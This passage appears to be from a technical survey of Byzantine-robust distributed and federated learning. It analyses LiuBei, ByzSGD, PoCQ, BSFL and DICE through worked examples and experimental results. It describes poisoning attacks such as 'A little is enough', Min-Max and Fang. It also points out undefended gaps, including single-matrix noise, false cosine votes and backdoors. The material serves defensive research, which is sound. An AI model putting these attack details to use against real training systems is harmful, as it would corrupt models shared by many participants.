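LiuBei's limits apply to separate sets of machines, so an attacker who controls four of the seven workers breaks the guarantee even if all four servers are honest. In Xu and Klabjan's later theorems, by contrast, each participant does both jobs and attackers can choose how to divide themselves.

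### Averaging the gradients that lie closest together

Each server combines the gradients by *minimum-diameter averaging*, or MDA. It considers every group of n − f gradients out of the n, picks the group whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. With 20 workers and f = 8, it compares 125,970 groups.

The table shows MDA for a model with one parameter, four honest workers and three malicious ones.

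| Honest gradients | Honest average | Each false gradient | MDA result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.05 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 1.1, 2.4 | 1.05 | −2.1 | −1.55 |

MDA excludes the obviously false gradients in the first row. In the other two rows, the attackers place their gradients close enough to the lowest honest gradient that MDA picks a group of three false gradients and one honest one. This does limited harm when the honest gradients are close together. When they are noisy, as in the last row, the result has the wrong sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

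MDA therefore guarantees progress only if the noise in an honest gradient, measured by its standard deviation, is less than (n − f)/(2f) times the length of the true gradient. With seven workers and f = 3, the limit is 0.67, and the last row exceeds it. Other robust rules have similar conditions, some of them much stricter. For 18 workers and f = 5, the limit is 1.3 for MDA but only 0.08 for Multi-Krum, a widely used alternative.

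The condition has to hold throughout training, but the true gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum, while the noise usually doesn't. The proof that the gradient tends to zero therefore doesn't cover the usual case. When El Mhamdi and colleagues discuss their experiments, they claim only that such rules bring the model to within some distance of a minimum.

### Two checks on a server's model

A worker could guard against false models by downloading all the servers' models and taking a robust average. To reduce communication, a LiuBei worker instead downloads one model, from a different server each time, and checks it with two filters. If the model fails either filter, the worker tries the next server.

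Both filters start from the worker's forecast of the next model, which it gets by applying its latest gradient to its current model. For the *Lipschitz filter*, the worker computes a new gradient on the downloaded model and divides the change in its gradient by the distance between its current model and the forecast. If that distance is 0.01 and the gradient changes from 1.00 to 0.98, the ratio is 2. If a false model changes the gradient to −1.5, the ratio is 250. With four servers, one of them possibly malicious, the worker accepts a model only if its ratio is no higher than the 75th percentile of earlier ratios.

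If the ratios had the same distribution throughout training, this rule would reject about a quarter of honest models. In a test without attackers, workers rejected fewer than 1 per cent, perhaps because the ratios fell during training and new ones were almost always below the older ones.

The *models filter* limits the distance between the forecast and the downloaded model. Without it, a malicious server could pass the Lipschitz filter with a model that is far from the right one but has a plausible gradient. The Lipschitz filter is still needed because the server could otherwise send a nearby model that takes training in the wrong direction.

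The distance limit is loose. With 20 workers, eight of them assumed malicious, and the experiments' settings, it starts at about 375 times the length of a single update. Assuming only one malicious worker raises it to about 4,755 times. The limit comes from the noise condition for MDA, which allows more noise when there are fewer attackers. The filter therefore gives weaker protection against malicious servers when a group expects fewer malicious workers.

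### Bringing the servers back together

Malicious workers can send different gradients to different servers, so the honest servers' models, which would otherwise be identical, drift apart. Every T steps, the servers exchange their models. For each parameter, a server finds the median of the n values, averages the n − f values closest to that median and adopts the result. The workers then download all the models and combine them in the same way.

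To find how large T can be, El Mhamdi and colleagues first show that two honest servers' MDA results differ by at most three times the largest distance between honest gradients. Let K be the largest acceptable distance between honest models, γ the learning rate, and l a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. Each step then adds at most 3γlK to the distance between two honest models. The total stays below K for

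T ≤ 1/(3γl)

steps, which is 333 in their experiments.

This calculation assumes that honest gradients differ only because the workers have different models. But workers with the same model and different batches also compute different gradients, so the models can drift faster. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) includes this noise in its analysis of a successor called ByzSGD. In that analysis, the expected distance between honest models shrinks to zero only as the learning rate does.

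### Three servers or four

LiuBei needs 3f + 1 servers because of the Lipschitz filter. Out of every n models that a worker downloads, the filter accepts about n − f, and up to f of those may be false. Honest models are then a majority only if n − 2f > f, so n must be greater than 3f.

According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, more than 2f servers would be enough if the workers instead contacted every server in every step and took a robust average of the models. They chose to require more servers because communication is the main bottleneck. A gradient is as large as the model, and the largest network they test takes up 239 megabytes.

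LiuBei reduces communication only modestly, because every worker sends its gradient to every server under either method. To tolerate one malicious server with 20 workers, LiuBei needs four servers, which receive 80 gradients and send 20 models per step, or 100 transfers. Using a robust average of models from three servers would take 60 gradients and 60 models, or 120 transfers. These figures leave out rejected models and the periodic exchange.

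With three servers, a malicious one can also stop the two honest servers' models from getting closer, a problem that four servers can solve. Suppose the honest servers have 0.40 and 0.50 for some parameter, and the malicious server sends 0.40 to the first and 0.50 to the second. Each honest server takes the median of the three values and keeps what it had. The same difficulty underlies Lamport and colleagues' one-third limit for nearly equal values, which applies when messages are unsigned. With four servers, suppose the honest ones have 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50. If the malicious server again sends each one its own value, LiuBei's exchange reduces the largest difference from 0.10 to at most 0.067.

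The lower threshold therefore protects workers from a single false model, but it does not ensure that the honest servers' models converge. Signed broadcasts would solve this, but they require the extra message rounds that LiuBei is designed to avoid.

### GuanYu and networks without a time limit

LiuBei relies on a known limit on message delays, but GuanYu, the same group's earlier algorithm, does not. In every step, GuanYu's workers take the median of the servers' models, and the servers take the median of one another's models. This requires three rounds of communication per step instead of the usual two. GuanYu's proof assumes that honest servers' models stay within a fixed distance of one another, whereas LiuBei's periodic exchange is meant to ensure this.

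Without a time limit, a server cannot distinguish a slow honest worker from a malicious one that stays silent. It can therefore wait for only n − f gradients, and f of those may still be false. For most of the gradients it receives to be honest, there must be at least 3f + 1 workers. With 20 workers, this allows at most six attackers, compared with nine for LiuBei.

ByzSGD also has a version for such networks. Its servers exchange models only periodically, which removes GuanYu's extra round from most steps. ByzSGD needs 3f + 2 servers. The additional server ensures that the exchange brings the honest servers' models closer together on average, even though each server receives models from only some of the others. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe this problem as easier than consensus, because the servers do not have to process every update in the same order.

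### What the 2019 experiments measured

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested LiuBei on CPUs, without graphics cards, using 20 workers and image classifiers with up to 63 million parameters. The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. LiuBei used four servers and GuanYu used five to tolerate one malicious server. Plain TensorFlow, a standard training framework, used one server.

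When nobody attacked, LiuBei's final accuracy was about 5 per cent below plain TensorFlow's, and training took about 24 per cent longer. LiuBei processed up to 70 per cent more updates per second than GuanYu, with the largest gains for large models. For the version of ByzSGD that uses the same two filters, El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 24 to 176 per cent, depending on the setting.

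In the test with malicious workers, the attackers used "A little is enough", which changes each parameter's gradient by an amount small enough to stay plausible. The damage became clear when more than a fifth of the workers were malicious. With eight attackers among 20 workers, which is within LiuBei's limit, accuracy fell from 67 per cent to about 40 per cent.

In that test, batches of 32 images were enough to satisfy MDA's noise condition with one malicious worker, but with five, the honest gradients were too noisy even in batches of 256. Larger batches reduce the noise but require more computation per step. In practice, then, the group could tolerate far fewer malicious workers than the 2f + 1 bound allows.

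A malicious server did much less harm. One of the four servers reversed the model's sign, set a tenth of its parameters to zero, replaced them with random numbers or multiplied each by 1.035. None of these models passed both filters, and training reached its usual accuracy. The tests do not include malicious workers who send different gradients to different servers, the attack that the periodic exchange is meant to counter.

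### Untrusted servers and training without servers since 2025

A malicious server may try to extract the workers' data rather than corrupt the model. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a server that alters the parameters it sends so that the workers' replies reveal their training data. The workers use the altered model without checking it. LiuBei's filters test whether a model is a plausible next step, not whether it exposes data. Copying the server also increases the risk of exposure, because each copy receives every worker's gradient.

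Workers can hide their data by adding noise, but noise makes false gradients harder to recognise. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a limit on how well any method can handle malicious workers while hiding each user's contribution. The paper assumes a trusted server.

With trusted data, training can also succeed when more than half the workers are malicious. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), 60 per cent of the workers trained on images with false labels. When 1,500 trusted images were used to help combine the updates, accuracy reached 91 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a model trained on those images alone. With only 100 trusted images, accuracy still reached 89 per cent. But when the trusted images covered only five of the ten classes, training became unstable and final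 accuracy fell to 64 per cent. Like the verified observations of Charikar and colleagues, the trusted images remove the need for an honest majority, but they have to come from someone who can be trusted.

Other researchers remove the server. *RESIST* (2025) points out that a central server is a single point of failure, and has participants exchange models with their neighbours instead. Each participant then acts as both worker and server, since the model it sends is its own contribution and also its neighbours' source for the shared result.

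In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues listed robust training without servers and with little communication as an open problem. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), earlier robust methods generally needed every participant to contact all or most of the others. With 100 participants, full contact means 9,900 messages per round. The paper's method, RPEL, needs far fewer, and it was more robust than fixed-network methods that used the same amount of communication. The main difficulty was working out how many attackers an honest participant might encounter, because the participant's robust average depends on that number.

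The number of attackers that can be tolerated can depend on where they are. In *FedSharp* (2026), the participants form a ring, and each sends its model to the next few in line. The attackers' positions are random. Suppose 20 of 100 participants are malicious and each participant hears from the five before it. On average, attackers will be a majority of the five for about four of the 80 honest participants. If the attackers could choose their positions, they could form six well-spaced groups of three and be a majority for 18 honest participants.

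*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) observes that most defences for training without servers start only after a malicious participant has become another participant's neighbour. It treats the choice of neighbours as part of the defence.

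## Signed evidence against poisoners and false validators in federated learning

BC-UCB's validators can prove only one kind of misconduct, a commander sending two conflicting lists. Proof of Contribution Quality (PoCQ), a system designed for groups of hospitals, also produces evidence against validators who rate others falsely. In *federated learning*, participants train a shared model on their own private data and share only their *updates*, the changes that training makes to the model's parameters. PoCQ has no server, so the participants average the updates themselves.

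*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) tests the system against both kinds of attacker. Poisoners attack the estimate by sending harmful updates. False validators attack the consensus by voting to reject good updates to damage a rival's reputation.

### One round of PoCQ

Every participant trains the model and also validates a few of the others. A round has six steps:

1. Each participant trains the current model and publishes a signed *commitment*. This contains a hash of its update (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update) and the size of the change to each of the model's weight matrices. In the tests, four sizes summarise about 1.66 million parameters.
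2. After the commitment period closes, the participant sends its full update to between four and six validators. A public rule picks them from the previous block, so anyone can work out who validates whom.
3. Each validator checks the update against the commitment. It then takes the median size and the median direction of the other updates it holds, including its own.
4. The validator rejects the update if at least two of the four sizes are more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it. It also rejects an update that points against the median direction, with a cosine below −0.1. (The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.)
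5. The validator signs its vote and publishes it with the four ratios and the cosine.
6. The group removes anyone whose published record breaks a rule, and discards that participant's votes. It accepts an update if more than half of the remaining votes, weighted by reputation, are in favour. The new model is the old one plus the average of the accepted updates, also weighted by reputation.

Participants must commit to their updates before they see the others', so a poisoner cannot tailor its update to the honest ones from the same round.

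### From a false vote to removal

Suppose a validator compares an update with five others. For the first matrix, the update's size is 1.2 and the others' sizes are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the ratio is 1.2, well within the limits. If the other ratios are similar and the cosine is 0.3, a vote to reject contradicts the validator's own figures. The validator could instead publish a false ratio of 3, but all the sizes are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. In both cases the validator's signed message is enough to prove the offence, and the group permanently removes the validator.

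The cosine is harder to check, because only the assigned validators have the full updates. A participant whose update was rejected can challenge the vote. The validator must then disclose the updates it used, and the earlier commitments prevent it from substituting others.

Nobody else may bring a challenge, so a validator can safely publish a false cosine to help an accomplice. A poisoner who reverses the sign of its update leaves all four sizes unchanged and fails only the direction test. If nine of 20 participants collude, five randomly chosen validators will include at least three of the poisoner's accomplices about a third of the time. The previous block determines the validators before anyone commits, so the poisoner can wait for such a round. Abed and colleagues do not test this attack.

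A participant whose update fails the statistical tests loses reputation rather than being permanently removed, because an honest hospital with unusual patients may fail them too. Reputation starts at 0.5 and stays fixed for the first five rounds. After that, each rejection multiplies it by 0.9 and then subtracts 0.1. Three rejections in a row bring it from 0.5 to 0.094, below the limit of 0.1, and the group suspends the participant for five rounds. Repeat suspensions last 10, 20 and then 40 rounds.

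### Tests with three, six and nine false validators

The experiments use PathMNIST, a set of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. Twenty simulated participants train a small image classifier for 50 rounds. In the results below, each participant has a different mix of classes, and accuracy is the average over the last ten rounds. The false validators vote to reject every update they receive.

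| Attackers among 20 participants | Attackers caught | Honest participants lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.59% |
| 3 false validators | 3 | 0 | 76.65% |
| 6 false validators | 6 | 0 | 76.77% |
| 9 false validators | 9 | 0 | 75.80% |
| 6 false validators and 4 poisoners | The 6 validators | 4 | 67.72% |
| 4 who resend their own old update | 4 | 0 | 77.15% |
| 4 who copy another's update | 4 | 0 | 77.65% |
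| 4 who resend an old update with small changes | 2 | 0 | 74.93% |
| 4 who copy another's update with small changes | 0 | 0 | 77.20% |

In all three coalitions, PoCQ removed every false validator and no honest participant. With nine of 20 validators malicious (45 per cent), accuracy was within two points of the run without attackers. Some of that loss may come from the removals, since these attackers lied only in their votes and removing them also took away their training data.

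The size of the coalition matters little here, because each false vote contradicts public figures, which also makes the attack easy to catch. A more careful validator would lie only about the cosine, and nothing in the public record would contradict its vote. The group would then depend on challenges, which Abed and colleagues do not report testing separately.

### Six false validators and four poisoners together

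PoCQ did much worse in the mixed test. It again caught all six false validators, but the four poisoners remained in the group, and the group suspended four honest participants. Accuracy fell to 67.72 per cent. The same numbers of attackers had done little harm when each type acted alone, with accuracy at 76.77 per cent for six false validators and 76.37 per cent for four poisoners of the same type.

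The removals raised the poisoners' share of the group from four of 20 participants to four of 14 once the false validators had gone, and to four of ten after the suspensions. A larger share makes poisoners more likely to distort the medians that validators use. Suppose an honest validator with five assigned participants judges an honest update from one of them by comparing it with the validator's own update and those of the other four. If the assignments are random, poisoners supply at least three of those five comparison updates about 2 per cent of the time in the full group, 7 per cent in the group of 14 and 24 per cent in the group of ten. The honest update may then look like the unusual one, and further suspensions make the problem worse.

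The numbers in this test would satisfy the conditions of Xu and Klabjan's Theorem 3, which also relies on catching the consensus attackers. With ten honest participants, there are fewer than nine estimator-only attackers, and fewer than nine of the 20 participants attack the consensus. But the theorem assumes all honest participants estimate the same quantities, whereas hospitals with different patients produce different updates.

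### Why updates inside the honest range pass

Abed and colleagues also test five kinds of poisoning, each with four poisoners and no false validators. Two are blind attacks, in which the poisoner adds random noise to its update or reverses its sign. In the other three, the poisoners see all the honest updates before making their own, which PoCQ's commitments should prevent. In "A little is enough", which El Mhamdi and colleagues also used, the poisoners send the honest average shifted by a plausible amount. In Min-Max, they shift their update as far as they can while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. In Fang, the attack used in the mixed test, they tailor their update to the averaging rule they expect.

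| Attack by 4 of 20 participants | Poisoned updates excluded | Accuracy with plain averaging | Accuracy with PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93% | 74.65% | 76.81% |
| Reversed sign | 91% | 67.94% | 77.21% |
| A little is enough | 0% | 77.02% | 76.74% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 75.55% | 76.25% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 76.76% | 76.37% |

A statistical test can only detect whether an update is unusual. When participants have different data, honest updates vary widely, so the test's limits have to be wide too. A poisoner who starts from the average of the honest updates has an advantage, because averaging largely cancels out the peculiarities of each participant's data. In the "A little is enough" attack, the false updates had an average cosine of 0.69 with the reference direction, compared with 0.23 for honest ones. A stricter limit on the cosine would therefore exclude honest updates first.

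Accuracy stayed high under these three attacks mainly because there were only four poisoners. Plain averaging, which excludes nobody, did about as well as PoCQ. The drop in accuracy may not stay small with a larger share of poisoners, and the mixed test suggests that it doesn't.

Abed and colleagues raised the number of poisoners to 11, but only for the two blind attacks. Under random noise, accuracy fell gradually from 77.2 to 73.1 per cent, because the attackers' errors have no common direction. Under reversed signs, accuracy was still 77.6 per cent with eight poisoners but fell to 13.2 per cent with ten, close to random guessing among nine classes. With ten, the poisoners supplied most of the updates in many comparisons, and validators rejected 96 per cent of honest updates.

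PoCQ's published limits also allow a stronger attack. An update fails the size test only if at least two of its four matrices are out of range, so a poisoner could add noise of any strength to a single matrix. Random noise is almost at right angles to the median direction, so the update would also pass the direction test. The final average does not limit the size of an accepted update, so one such update could ruin the model. The paper's experiments did not cover this attack because they spread the noise over all the parameters.

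Overall accuracy would also miss a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Abed and colleagues mention backdoors as a possible aim of poisoning but don't test them.

### Copied updates

A *free-rider* sends an update it didn't train so that it can receive the shared model without doing the work. If it resends its own old update or copies another participant's exactly, the update's hash is already on the ledger. PoCQ removed all four free-riders in tests of both strategies.

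A small change to a copied update produces a completely different hash. The reputation system caught two of the four free-riders when they altered their own old updates, but none when they altered copies of other participants' current updates. In the second case, accuracy was 77.20 per cent, compared with 77.59 without attackers. Any loss was small because a slightly altered copy of an honest update is still a good update, and there may have been none, since accuracy in the test with exact copies was slightly higher than with no attack.

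This undetected attack should be difficult for a free-rider working alone. The free-rider could copy a current update before committing only if the update's owner shared it early.

The rule against exact copies could also harm an honest participant. PoCQ's hash covers only the update, not the name of the participant who trained it. If an attacker saw an honest participant's commitment on its way to the ledger and recorded the same hash first, PoCQ would treat the honest participant as the copier and permanently remove them.

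### BSFL: a committee that scores whole groups

PoCQ publishes the figures behind each vote, which most committee systems do not. One that does not is BSFL, which Sokhankhosh, Hassan and Rouhani (2025) designed for *split learning* in *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches*. In split learning, participants train the first layers of a model and a server trains the rest, which reduces the participants' work.

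BSFL divides the participants into groups called *shards* and makes one member of each shard its server. The servers also form the committee. Each one tests the other shards' models on its own data and reports the *loss*, a measure of error. A program on the blockchain takes the median reported loss for each shard and averages the models of the K shards with the lowest medians. Committee members cannot serve twice in a row.

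Sokhankhosh and colleagues test BSFL on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. One experiment has nine participants, 33 per cent of them malicious, and the other has 36, 47 per cent of them malicious. The attackers train on poisoned data, and those on the committee vote for the worst models. With 36 participants, BSFL's loss was 0.339 without an attack and 0.325 under one. The loss of the same sharded system with a trusted server and no committee rose from 0.296 to 1.010 under attack.

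The committee therefore filtered out enough poisoned models to keep the loss low. Sokhankhosh and colleagues tested the poisoning and voting attacks only together, so their experiment doesn't show how the committee would cope with false votes alone. They also did not test poisoned updates designed to look honest.

The BSFL paper's conditions for security are an honest majority on the committee and a K less than half the number of shards. The experiments did not meet the second condition, with K = 2 for three shards and K = 3 for six. The first is hard to guarantee with 17 attackers among 36 participants, because BSFL chooses its first committee at random, and at least four of its six members would be honest only about 39 per cent of the time. Later committees are chosen using scores from the previous cycle, which should favour honest participants if the early scores are reliable.

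The committee also judges each shard as a whole, so if a shard's model is among the K best, BSFL includes the work of all its members. Only about 1.4 per cent of randomly chosen shards of six would have no attackers, so the early averages almost certainly included some poisoned work. BSFL later groups participants with similar scores, which should concentrate the attackers in the losing shards.

BSFL does not try to identify or expel attackers. A committee member's report depends on private data, so others cannot recompute it. An honest member with unusual data may give a good model a poor score.

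### DICE: copied results

In *DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a *requester* pays *workers* to adapt a large model to their private data and pays validators to check and combine the updates. Workers and validators can misbehave by submitting harmful work, copying someone else's, or not responding.

In DICE, a validator who copies another's result leaves evidence. All validators test updates on the same data, so honest ones get identical results. Each validator first publishes a hash of its result and a second hash of the result combined with its own blockchain address. The validators reveal their full results only after the group has agreed on the first hash. A copier can repeat another validator's first hash, but it can't produce the second for its own address without knowing the result. When the results are revealed, the copier is exposed because its second hash doesn't match the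 result and its address.

A shared test set also makes false results easier to prove than in BSFL. If two validators disagree about an update, a randomly chosen committee repeats the work and votes. A validator whose result differs from the committee's loses part of its deposit. The guarantee requires honest validators to hold more than two thirds of all deposits.

The evidence against workers is weaker. Validators detect copying by comparing the size of each layer's change with the sizes in earlier updates, and they reject an update if no layer differs. A worker could probably pass by slightly rescaling one layer of a copied update. In the experiments, the copiers resubmitted an honest worker's old update, which is easier to catch.

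To pass, a poisoned update has to reach a minimum score on the shared test data, and DICE adjusts this minimum as the model improves. When Lin and colleagues kept the minimum fixed, malicious workers collected between 9 and 11 per cent of the workers' rewards. With the adjustment, they collected nothing. These malicious workers trained on wrongly labelled examples. A backdoored update that scored well on the test data could still pass.

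The image experiments had 100 workers and 1,173 validators, and the language experiments had 50 workers and 678 validators. One fifth of the workers and one fifth of the validators were malicious and chose at random in each round between poisoning and copying. DICE paid the attackers nothing, and the models reached at least 96 per cent of the performance they would have had with honest participants and unlimited hardware. Lin and colleagues did not vary the malicious share, so the results don't show at what share the method fails.

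Malicious validators can also start disputes to create extra work for the others. In simulations without fines, they raised the share of checking tasks that each honest validator had to do from about 6–11 per cent to about 90 per cent. DICE brought the share back down by setting fines higher than anything a validator could gain from a dispute. But the simulated attackers started disputes only when it was profitable, so the test does not cover saboteurs willing to lose their deposits.

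### Failure to respond

DICE handles silent participants by setting a deadline for each stage. If a stage runs over, any active participant can end the task, and the requester decides whether to start again or keep the model as it is. Lin and colleagues take this rule from an earlier system and cite that work for tests of its effects.

As with a silent commander, a missing result does not prove guilt, especially since DICE allows for networks where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Withholding payment for missing work doesn't require establishing a motive, but it doesn't compensate the other participants if the task has to stop.

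Abed and colleagues count an unanswered PoCQ challenge as failed, but they do not make clear whether the group then removes the validator. If it does, an honest hospital that loses its connection during a challenge could be permanently expelled. If it doesn't, a false validator can avoid disclosing its figures by not answering.
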